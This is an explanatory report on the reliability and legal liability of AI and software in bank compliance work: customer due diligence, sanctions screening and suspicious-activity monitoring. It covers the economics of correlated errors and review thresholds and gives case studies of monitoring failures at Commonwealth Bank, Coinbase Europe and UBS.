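# Reliability and liability when AI does identity checks and regulatory compliance work

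## Customer checks, monitoring and the duties behind them

Banks and many other financial firms have a legal duty to know who their customers are, to refuse dealings with people and companies under government sanctions, and to report payments that look criminal to the authorities. Governments impose these duties to make it harder to launder money, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income, and to keep funds from terrorists and hostile states. The work of meeting these duties, called compliance, consists largely of the same few checks repeated for every customer and payment, so firms have long used software for much of it. They first used simple filters, then statistical models that learn from past cases, and most recently large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but the legal duty stays with the firm whatever tool it uses.

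The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces it, and bank supervisors, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, examine banks for compliance. A separate Treasury office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), administers sanctions. The supervisors also write a common manual for their examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which is the fullest public account of what a bank's staff and software have to do.

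### One customer, from application to report

Suppose a newly registered company that imports machine parts applies for a business account. Three shareholders own 50, 30 and 20 percent of it, and a hired manager runs it.

The bank first has to identify the company's "beneficial owners". Under the rule set out in FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, these are every individual who holds 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The importer's beneficial owners are its two larger shareholders and its manager, because the other shareholder holds only 20 percent. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verifies their identity from documents, other sources, or both. It must verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows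 who each person is, but it need not prove every detail.

When a customer applies online, software usually does most of the identity check. It reads the photographed passport or driving licence, looks for signs of forgery, compares the portrait with a live picture of the applicant's face and searches databases for the name and address. Staff take the cases that the software cannot settle. For cases where doubt remains, the bank's written procedures must say when to refuse the account, how far the customer may use it in the meantime and when to close it. When the customer is a company, the bank may accept the company's own word on who its owners are, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. If a company names three owners, even flawless identity software would confirm only that those three people are real. It would not show whether there is a fourth.

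Next the bank works out what the account is for and how risky the customer is. Together with the ownership check, this makes up customer due diligence (CDD), which bankers often call "know your customer" (KYC). According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the bank should weigh the products the customer uses, its type of business and where it operates, but each bank may choose its own risk categories and weights. A program often turns the answers on the application into a score. An importer that pays suppliers abroad, for example, will probably score higher than a dentist with one surgery. Staff review the high scores and may ask for more information, such as financial statements, the source of the owners' wealth or a list of main customers.

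The risk rating matters long after the account opens, because the bank judges later payments against the customer's profile. FFIEC warns that a wrong assessment can have a "cascading effect" on the bank's other controls. If the scoring program underrates the risk of one type of customer, the monitoring software will treat unusual payments by all customers of that type as normal.

For sanctions screening, software compares the names of the company, its owners and its manager, and later the people it pays, with government lists of people and firms the bank may not deal with. Because spellings differ between documents and alphabets, the software also searches for near matches and raises an alert for review each time it finds a match. A member of staff then compares birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers to see whether the importer's manager is the man on the list or merely shares his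 name. Examiners sample these decisions and, according to FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, expect people outside the business line to make them, so that colleagues who profit from the account don't decide. If the match is real, the bank may have to block the account. According to FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2007), the money is then held in a separate interest-bearing account until OFAC takes the person off the list, the sanctions programme ends or the customer obtains a licence for its release.

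Once the importer has passed the checks and started using its account, software and staff watch its payments for signs of crime, which is called transaction monitoring. At a small bank, an employee might read a daily report of large cash transactions. Large banks use automated systems, and FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* divides these into rule-based and "intelligent" ones. A rule might pick out cash deposits of about $3,000 each that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. An intelligent system compares an account with its own past or with a group of similar accounts, and adapts as data accumulate.

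Both approaches miss some suspicious activity, and the manual gives an example for each. A rule that reacts only to more than $10,000 in cash in one day will miss a customer who keeps every deposit slightly below that sum, a common way to avoid the report that banks must file on larger cash transactions. Comparing an account with its own history fails if the activity was unusual from the start. A check-cashing shop should be withdrawing cash to pay its clients, but if it has always deposited large amounts of cash, those deposits will look normal to a system that uses only that shop's history. People choose the thresholds, so FFIEC expects management to be able to explain them, senior staff to approve changes, and independent reviewers to test whether the system finds what it should.

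Suppose the importer receives five large transfers in one month from companies that have nothing to do with machine parts. The software raises an alert, but this proves little because an inheritance or the sale of a building can look much the same in the data. An analyst reviews the CDD file and the account, searches the news, and either closes the alert with a reason or escalates it. An authorized individual or committee then decides whether the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

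A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to establish what the crime was; that is law enforcement's job. It has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software flags the payment. Time the alert spends in a queue is therefore extra, limited only by the expectation that the review take a "reasonable period of time".

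Nobody at the bank may tell the importer about the report.

### Misses and false alarms

Each of these steps can produce two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a case that the system should have flagged or rejected but did not. A false positive, or false alarm, is a case that it flagged or rejected without cause.

A missed crime harms the public first. Criminals keep their proceeds, their victims are less likely to recover anything, and the police never receive a lead. The firm suffers later, if a supervisor discovers the gap. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but it does more harm to the innocent customer whose payment stalls, whose application fails, or whose account the bank blocks or closes. A two-week delay can ruin an importer whose suppliers are waiting for money.

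For any given system, lowering the alert threshold catches more criminals but also flags more innocent people. The bank can count these false alarms because analysts review and close each one, but misses stay hidden unless someone checks the cases that raised no alert.

A customer flagged by mistake has little recourse. The bank cannot disclose that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists, and federal law protects it from civil suits over filing the report or keeping it secret. Closing the account is a separate decision, which FFIEC leaves to the bank's own standards. However, in FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, supervisors encourage banks to manage risk customer by customer and not to turn away whole categories of people.

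A 2025 presidential order told supervisors to find and penalise "debanking", the closing of accounts over a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), federal prosecutors had reportedly sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks by June 2026 to learn which customers they had dropped and why. The order targets discrimination, so it does little for a customer who loses an account because software confused two names. But it means a bank can no longer assume that closing a doubtful account is the safe choice.

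### Liability for one wrong case, liability for a bad system

American law judges sanctions errors and monitoring errors by different tests.

Civil liability for breaking sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalise a firm that dealt with a listed person regardless of intent or carelessness. Good faith affects the size of the penalty but is no defence. American Express settled a case in 2022 for $430,500 that followed from one analyst's mistake. According to OFAC, the company's screening software correctly raised a "high confidence" alert in May 2018, within days of a man's addition to the sanctions list. His name, date of birth and Venezuelan identity number all matched. An analyst closed the alert by mistake, although the company's own procedure required a second review of every such alert. Another analyst, following up a news item, found the connection on June 26, seven weeks after the listing.

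The BSA mostly sets a programme standard, under which the authorities judge whether a firm's system of controls was adequate, not whether every case was right. The required programme has five parts: internal controls, independent testing, a person in charge, training, and risk-based due diligence with continuing monitoring. FFIEC concedes that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. Examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to file a report if it had a sound process for deciding on reports and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there are signs of bad faith. They treat individual risk ratings in much the same way. The duty to report still applies to each suspicious transaction, so this tolerance is a matter of how supervisors enforce the law.

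In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express's national bank $350 million. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), the OCC found that the bank's programme was not "reasonably designed" to secure compliance. The bank had based its risk assessment on its fairly narrow range of deposit accounts and paid too little attention to credit and charge cards, its main business. Over a decade it failed to identify and report in time about $13 billion of suspected trade-based laundering, in which criminals move value under cover of commercial sales. The OCC also criticised the bank's staff expertise, training and independent testing.

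The two penalties fit the two tests. The sanctions case turned on one alert and cost less than half a million dollars. The BSA case concerned a whole line of business that the controls barely covered, and it cost about 800 times as much. BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Stephen Squeri, did not expect the fine and the cost of repairs to change the company's financial guidance for 2026 or 2027. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. The U.S. Treasury announced a larger case the same year, with penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America.

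FinCEN imposes civil penalties for "willful" violations of the BSA. A footnote in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which Bank of America signed, explains that in civil cases the government need only show reckless disregard (roughly, ignoring an obvious risk) or willful blindness (deliberately avoiding knowledge). It does not have to show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive, and Bank of America admitted willfulness only in this sense. A software gap that nobody could reasonably have noticed would probably not meet this test, but a firm could well meet it without a single dishonest employee if managers leave open a gap shown in a test report because closing it would mean hiring more analysts.

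These tests may change, because FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to limit enforcement over how an established programme is run to "significant or systemic" failures.

### Watching payments and watching the rules

"Regulatory monitoring" can mean watching transactions for breaches of the rules, as in the importer's case, or tracking changes in the rules themselves. For the second, a person or program reads what the authorities publish, works out which parts apply to the firm, and gets the firm's procedures and software settings updated.

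The second job is hard because official texts differ in force and go out of date at different speeds. For the check on the importer's owners, for example, the FFIEC manual's chapter on ownership requires a bank that relies on its existing records to confirm that they are still accurate each time the company opens another account. FinCEN has since granted relief from the duty to identify and verify the owners again at every new account. In November 2026, it proposed to write that relief into the rule and to specify what a bank must collect about each owner, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reported. A compliance officer has to know that the relief already applies, that the proposal is not yet binding, and that the manual is out of date on this point.

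The manual's chapter on suspicious activity opens with a notice that refers examiners to official answers from January 2021 and October 2025 for the current position on several subjects, including whether a bank must document a decision not to file a report. The older text on those subjects remains below the notice. According to the Federal Reserve's copy of the 2025 answers, they clarify existing requirements and do not change them.

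## Why systematic errors are costlier than occasional ones

Automating this work without checking each result saves a firm money only if the error rate times the cost of an error is less than the saving per case. If automation saves s dollars per case and an error costs L dollars, the firm breaks even at an error rate of s/L.

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A language model that drafts marketing emails saves $2 of a copywriter's time per draft, and a bad draft costs $20 in corrections and lost goodwill, so the model breaks even at an error rate of 10 percent. Another program completes due diligence files on new customers and saves $50 per file, but a wrong file costs $50,000 on average in repairs, lawyers and fines, so the program breaks even at 0.1 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, a tool would earn $1.60 on each marketing draft and lose $950 on each due diligence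 file, although a file saves 25 times as much labour.

This sum uses a fixed cost per error, but in compliance work the cost depends heavily on how many other files went wrong for the same reason.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose the firm completes 100,000 due diligence files a year at an error rate of 0.1 percent. If errors occur independently, about 100 files a year are wrong. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 10, so the count will be between 70 and 130 in nearly every year. Suppose instead that all the errors come from a single fault, such as a program that skips a column in a company register, and that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that the fault exists and spoils every file. The average is still 100 wrong files a year, but the standard deviation is about 3,160. Nearly every year has no errors, but about once in a thousand years all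 100,000 files are wrong.

Most real faults fall between these extremes, because they cause errors in only one kind of file. The variance of the number of errors, which is the square of the standard deviation, is n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of files, p is the error rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in any two files. This correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for the single fault. With 100,000 files, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 316.

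If every wrong file cost $50,000 whatever its cause, the average loss would be $5 million a year in both cases, exactly what the automation saves. But American supervisors treat the two cases differently. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal banking agencies issue joint statement on enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), isolated or technical violations generally bring no enforcement action. FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau would seek civil penalties "where we see pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) cites the remark alongside FinCEN's recent proposal to write the same policy into its rules. Another law firm's summary of that proposal, McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, lists data problems that materially weaken a firm's defences among the serious failures, and a program that skips a column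 could easily be one of these.

The break-even rate therefore falls as errors become more correlated. A single wrong file that the supervisor ignores might cost $500 to fix, so the break-even rate for due diligence would be 10 percent, the same as for marketing drafts. If one fault spoils 1,000 files and leads to $50 million in fines and repairs, each file costs $50,000 and the break-even rate falls to 0.1 percent. Sanctions screening is an exception because liability is strict.

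### How many clean files it takes

A firm that wants to rely on an error rate of 0.1 percent has to demonstrate it. If the true rate is p, the chance that n audited files are all clean is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean files, the firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 files with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. An audit of 300 clean files shows only that the rate is below 1 percent, and at 1 percent the due diligence program would lose $450 a file.

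A bank that opens 100,000 accounts a year can afford this audit. If each manual check costs $50, the same amount that automation saves per account, the audit's 3,000 checks cost $150,000 against savings of $5 million. A firm with 2,000 new customers a year could check every one of them and still have too few cases for the proof.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the audited files are independent. Statements from one account or invoices from one supplier may not be, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which proposes a method for testing software that reads financial documents. If 3,000 audited files came through 30 agents, 100 from each, and errors within one agent's files had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to roughly 275 independent files, and the bound would be about 1.1 percent.

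Random audits often miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of customer. If software gets every file wrong from a small jurisdiction that accounts for 0.1 percent of customers, a random sample of 300 files will include none of those files about three times in four. Because every file is wrong, checking one or two from each jurisdiction would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to sort the files that way. Showing an error rate below 0.1 percent separately for each of 20 kinds of customer would take 60,000 files.

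This evidence applies to one version of the software and one mix of customers. If the vendor replaces the model, or the bank starts accepting customers from a new country, the old clean files are weak evidence of the new error rate. A bank that changes its model four times a year needs about 12,000 audited files a year. Lonkar's framework therefore provides for requalifying a system while it is in use.

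### Steps that must all succeed

A due diligence file takes many steps, such as reading documents, finding the owners, searching the lists and setting the risk rating. If a program gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 82 percent of the time. To get 99.9 percent of files right, it could fail at each step no more than about once in 20,000 times.

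That calculation is too pessimistic, because failures bunch together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting mugs in a picture, arranged in families of four near-identical tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. It had an estimated 92.4 percent chance of getting all 16 tries at a family right (four per prompt), compared with about 70 percent if errors were independent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 percent of single tries and 63 percent of whole families right, compared with about 23 percent of families if errors were independent. These results are weak evidence of how often models fail at compliance work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. Failures also bunched together in *CLASHarness*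 (2026), a test of agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 5 passed 63 percent of individual checks and completed 25.2 percent of tasks without a failed check, compared with 10.8 percent if failures were independent.

When errors bunch in the same files, any single file is more likely to be entirely correct, but across 100,000 files the wrong ones tend to share a cause. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average across 18 models, about half of the failures on whole families of prompts came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from answers that varied between runs. A bank can catch the varying answers by running each file several times and comparing the results, but this will not catch errors that a model makes every time.

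### Errors that give no signal

A due diligence file that omits an owner looks exactly like a complete one, and nothing happens until an examiner or the police look at that customer, perhaps years later. Errors in other kinds of work often surface sooner. A programmer usually learns within minutes that code has failed a test, and a marketing email that offends people brings complaints the same day.

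*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes in the cost of verification both the time a person spends checking and "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected". If a fault causes errors in 1 percent of 100,000 files a year, a firm that finds it within a week has about 20 files to repair. If the firm takes five years to find it, there are 5,000, and many of those customers will have been moving money in the meantime.

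### Staff make systematic errors too

People repeat mistakes too. A badly written procedure misleads everyone who follows it, and the decade of missed trade-based laundering at American Express's bank began with a risk assessment that mainly covered the wrong products. The break-even calculation above also assumed that staff make no errors. If analysts get 0.3 percent of files wrong, and their errors cost the same, the software's break-even error rate in the due diligence example rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, because only its additional errors should count against it.

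This reply is a strong argument against any standard that demands perfection from software. It is weaker on correlation, because evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that different language models make more similar errors than different people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, compared with four to six for human annotators, depending on the dataset. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. The figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

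Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies, but better models may not help here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 newer models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle but rarely failed its three near-copies.

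A hundred analysts who follow the same sound procedure will still make scattered mistakes, while one model doing all their work will make the same mistake wherever the same circumstances recur. Analysts can also ask a colleague why a form looks odd. These differences make staff less likely to fail all at once, but no better on average.

Shared errors can also harm innocent customers, because every bank's software may reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm everywhere raises the risk that someone will be completely excluded. In simulated hiring, however, Kim and colleagues found that when 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms' interview decisions had been independent, almost every applicant would have gotten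 at least one.

### A second model as checker

If one model repeats its mistakes, a firm might have a different one check its work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study from the bank Capital One and Columbia University, calculate how much this helps. If one checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims, another wrongly accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. If the first checker also makes all of the second's errors, the figure is 5 percent, ten times as high, though each checker is as accurate as before.

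How often both models in a real pair are wrong depends on how correlated their errors are. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, reading their verdicts from their internal activity, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the 10 and 5 percent example, those correlations give shared error rates of about 2.9 and 2.2 percent. Buying the second model from another developer helps a little, but the shared error rate is still more than four times the rate for independent errors. The directly measured benefit was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for mixed pairs, and another way of reading the verdicts reversed the order.

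There is a limit to what adding models can fix, because a vote can't produce a right answer that none of the models gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

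Checking an AI's answers against an independent source catches more errors than having a checker reread the same material. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put false figures into the material a small model used to answer financial questions. When all the material was corrupt and nobody checked, every answer was wrong and unflagged. A checker reading the same material cut the share of wrong, unflagged answers to 65 percent, and checking against an independent source cut it to 23 percent. For a bank, an independent check would mean looking the company up in a public register, rather than asking a second program to reread the customer's ownership form.

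### Finding the fault and running the files again

Software does have one large advantage over staff, which is that its work can be rerun. If a firm has kept the inputs and knows which version of the program handled each file, it can correct the fault and rerun every affected file in a few days. It cannot do the same with a judgement an analyst made three years ago. Rerunning files limits the cost of repairs, but in the example of 1,000 spoiled files, most of the $50 million is probably the fine. A rerun also does not reverse payments that have already left, and a late report is still late.

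Someone also has to notice a systematic error, and automatic tests can contain the same mistake. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document tasks typical of regulated finance through four models, using synthetic files with a known answer key for most of them. One answer in the key wrongly classed a customer as meeting size thresholds when the customer fell just short of them. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake, and the data passed every automatic check. Ahuja found the mistake only because one result seemed implausible. A bank that encodes a rule wrongly and then tests its software against that encoding has the same problem, and rerunning its files would not reveal the error.

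### Letting the software decline

The strongest answer to the break-even calculation is that a firm need not automate every case. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. The idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits that paper with the first optimal rule for weighing the cost of an error against the cost of refusing to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that later work describes such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Answering fewer cases can lower the selective risk.

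The error rate for each file therefore matters more than the average. A program that is wrong on 2 percent of due diligence files overall would ruin the firm if nobody reviewed its work, but it could still be profitable if people review the 40 percent of files it is least sure of and it is almost always right on the rest. Lonkar derives a rule for sending doubtful cases to people that accounts for the cost of review and the errors reviewers make. On the figures used here, a reviewer who costs $50 a file and never errs should see every file with a chance of error above 0.1 percent. If the reviewer gets 0.3 percent of files wrong, the threshold rises to 0.4 percent.

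How much work this saves depends on how well the program's confidence predicts its errors. In Ahuja's tests, people had to check all the output of a tool that stated no confidence, since they had no basis for skipping any of it. Asking the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49 percent, and undetected errors stayed within 1 percent of the extracted items in 17 of 20 set-ups. Making the tool check its own answers cut the share to 44 percent, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and kept errors within the limit in only 16 set-ups. Even the 1 percent limit is ten times the break-even rate in the due diligence example, and because a file contains many items, the share of files with an error could be higher still.

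A firm sets the confidence threshold by testing the program on cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper bound on the error rate at each possible threshold and picks the largest threshold whose bound stays within the chosen limit. By the 3/n rule, the firm needs about 3,000 accepted files without an error to promise an error rate below 0.1 percent among accepted files. Automating only the easy cases makes that rate easier to achieve, but the firm still needs as many error-free files to prove it.

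Confidence scores can also become outdated. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose reliability drifts, so that the same score comes to mean a higher risk. A program that has misread a rule will also apply its misreading to every file with full confidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. Over that period, models got better at telling their good answers from their bad ones on one set, but showed no clear gain on the other, which had more open-ended tasks. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

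A firm can protect itself against confident errors by having people also review some of the files the software passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits, where agencies must keep payment errors under a target. When the AI caught only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if reviewers looked only at flagged cases, and 25 met it if reviewers also did ordinary checks on unflagged ones. Ordinary review is also the only way to find the types of error that the AI cannot detect. The combined approach was still vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes, because flagged cases got no second look. When reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the real errors they were shown, 24 jurisdictions met the target.

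## Coinbase Europe and UBS: one software gap, thousands of missed checks

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Irish company of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS all broke anti-money-laundering law on a mass scale through ordinary software and data faults, with no AI involved. In each case one cause affected thousands or millions of transactions, a kind of error that an average error rate hides. The firms differ in size and broke different laws, so their penalties are not directly comparable. But the records are unusually detailed and show what each firm knew and when.

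### A transaction code missing from a search

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced deposit machines that count cash and credit it at once, so a customer can send the money abroad minutes later. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. The bank's reporting program searched the machines' records for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank gave some cash deposits a third code to remove an error message customers were seeing in online banking, but nobody added the new code to the search.

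Over nearly three years the program skipped 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million, about 95 percent of the large cash deposits made through the machines. According to the agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), 1,656 of those deposits were linked to money-laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating.

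The program worked when the bank tested it at launch, and it kept filing reports for the two old codes. The missing reports equaled only 2.3 percent of the about 2.3 million that the whole bank filed over the period, a gap that is easy to overlook in a monthly total. A weekly comparison of the machines' deposits with the reports would have exposed it almost immediately, but the bank did not introduce one until September 2017.

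AUSTRAC found the gap by chance, after the bank reported a suspicious customer in August 2015 and mentioned two large deposits. AUSTRAC could not find the routine reports required for those deposits. Six weeks after AUSTRAC asked about them, the bank had traced the cause, corrected the search and filed all the missing reports.

The bank had a second fault at the same time. In October 2012 it merged data from two systems, which left a field blank for 778,370 accounts. The transaction monitoring rules relied on that field to tell personal accounts from commercial ones, so they did not work as intended for those accounts. The bank found this fault itself in June 2014 and corrected the code by September, but took until October 2015 to fill in the field for every affected account.

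### Five rules out of 21

Coinbase Europe, which serves customers in Europe and several other regions, outsourced its transaction monitoring to a US sister company, Coinbase Inc., but remained legally responsible for it. The monitoring software ran 21 rules. Five of them compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction (strings of characters that identify where crypto assets are held) with lists of addresses suspected of links to high-risk activity, such as ransomware. Three configuration errors made those five rules skip some transactions. For example, the program overlooked addresses that contained special characters such as "&", according to Coinbase's account as reported by Banking Dive.

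The errors dated from October 2020, and the Irish duty to monitor began in April 2021. Over the following year the five rules failed to check 30,442,437 transactions properly, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025). These were worth about €176 billion and made up 31 percent of the company's transactions.

The other 16 rules worked, and because customer numbers were surging, they raised more alerts than staff could review. A long queue of alerts can make it harder to notice that a monitoring system is missing things. Coinbase Inc. found the first error in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, when an outside firm reviewed the system, and corrected each within about three weeks. It did not tell Coinbase Europe. The Irish company first received a document describing the problem in February 2023 and asked no questions about the effect on its own customers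 until May.

Correcting the software helped only with new transactions, so the old ones had to be checked again. Coinbase Inc. finished running the five rules over them in August 2022, four months after the last correction, which left 184,790 transactions for people to review. That review did not start until May 2023 and ended in March 2025. It led Coinbase Europe to file 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about one for every 11,000 transactions missed, with a total value of just over €13 million. Some reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction.

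### Wires that never reached the monitoring system

UBS Financial Services had less excuse, because FinCEN had already fined it for the same gap. In December 2018 the firm paid $14.5 million, partly because its software had since 2004 recorded the dollar side of foreign-currency wires (bank transfers in other currencies) but not the other party or its country. UBS told FinCEN it expected to have a new monitoring system by the middle of 2019. Within weeks its senior executives knew they would miss that date, but nobody told FinCEN, and the system did not arrive until March 2021.

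In the meantime, UBS relied on a spreadsheet for its commodities accounts. Staff took a dozen steps to query four systems and paste the results together, at best once a quarter. The spreadsheet was supposed to flag any household that moved more than $300,000 in a month, but a coding error made it undercount the totals for about two years, and UBS missed alerts on hundreds of transactions. The firm's retail brokerage accounts had no substitute check at all. Some retail wires appeared in the spreadsheet by mistake, which could have prompted someone to ask who was monitoring the rest, but analysts closed those alerts as "generated in error".

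The new system also had gaps. UBS had connected it to a partial feed of the day's wires. Payments staff also changed the label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which stopped those wires from reaching the monitoring system. In a one-month sample, more than 5 percent of foreign-currency wires were missing, and about another 12 percent lacked some details of the other party. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that the system missed about 33 percent of the wires in one type of retail account.

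UBS checked the new model's performance every month, and the reports never showed a problem. According to FinCEN, nobody at UBS was responsible for tracing the data back to its source, and there was no queue for wires the system could not process. A more accurate model would have missed the same wires because it would never have received them, and its reports would have been just as clean. This is probably the most useful lesson for a firm replacing its monitoring rules with AI, since the new model will usually depend on the old data feeds.

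FINRA discovered in a routine examination that UBS had not repaired the old defect. Questions from FinCEN and other regulators led UBS to acknowledge in 2022 that the new system had defects too. UBS hired a consultant that August and added the missing queue in December. From January 2019 to June 2023, it failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion.

FinCEN identified hundreds of suspicious transactions that UBS had not reported on time and accurately, some of them unrelated to the wires. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brought a parallel case, said the late reports from the consultant's review covered thousands of transactions worth about $250 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*. The delays also made some reports less useful. One customer was the subject of a Mexican arrest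 warrant in 2021, and by the time UBS investigated a wire he had received, it could no longer establish who had sent the money.

### How many breaches one fault makes

In Australia each late report was a separate breach, with a maximum penalty of between A$11 million and A$18 million depending on the date. Even at A$11 million each, the maximum for the 53,506 late reports was about A$589 billion, roughly 60 times the bank's annual profit. The bank and AUSTRAC instead proposed a single penalty of A$125 million for all the late reports, or about A$2,300 each. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), a judge accepted that penalty as part of a A$700 million total.

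The same judgment also covers errors without a common cause. On 11 occasions the bank mistakenly failed to report a suspicion on time, and the penalty for these was A$15 million, or nearly A$1.4 million each. That is about 600 times the penalty for each late routine report, though a missed suspicion is more serious. The difference seems to cut against the view that systematic errors are penalised more heavily than isolated ones, but the single fault behind the late routine reports still drew a far larger total penalty, and the 11 failures came before a court only because they were part of a much larger case.

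Nobody knows how many transactions the rules should have checked on the 778,370 badly monitored accounts, so the breaches could not be counted individually. The court imposed a single penalty of A$100 million for the failure on those accounts. AUSTRAC puts the bank's admitted breaches at 53,750, a total that is correct only if all those accounts together count as one breach. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how serious a fault was.

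The Irish regulator found three breaches and based Coinbase Europe's fine on its turnover. It started with average annual turnover over the period of the breaches, €417.2 million. It rated the severity at seven out of ten, which meant 7 percent of that figure, or €29.2 million. The number of transactions affected the fine only as one of several reasons for that rating, along with negligence and the length of the breach. The regulator then raised the €29.2 million by 5 percent because the company had been slow to report the problem, and took off the maximum 30 percent discount for settling. The final fine was €21,464,734, or about 70 cents for each of the 30 million transactions.

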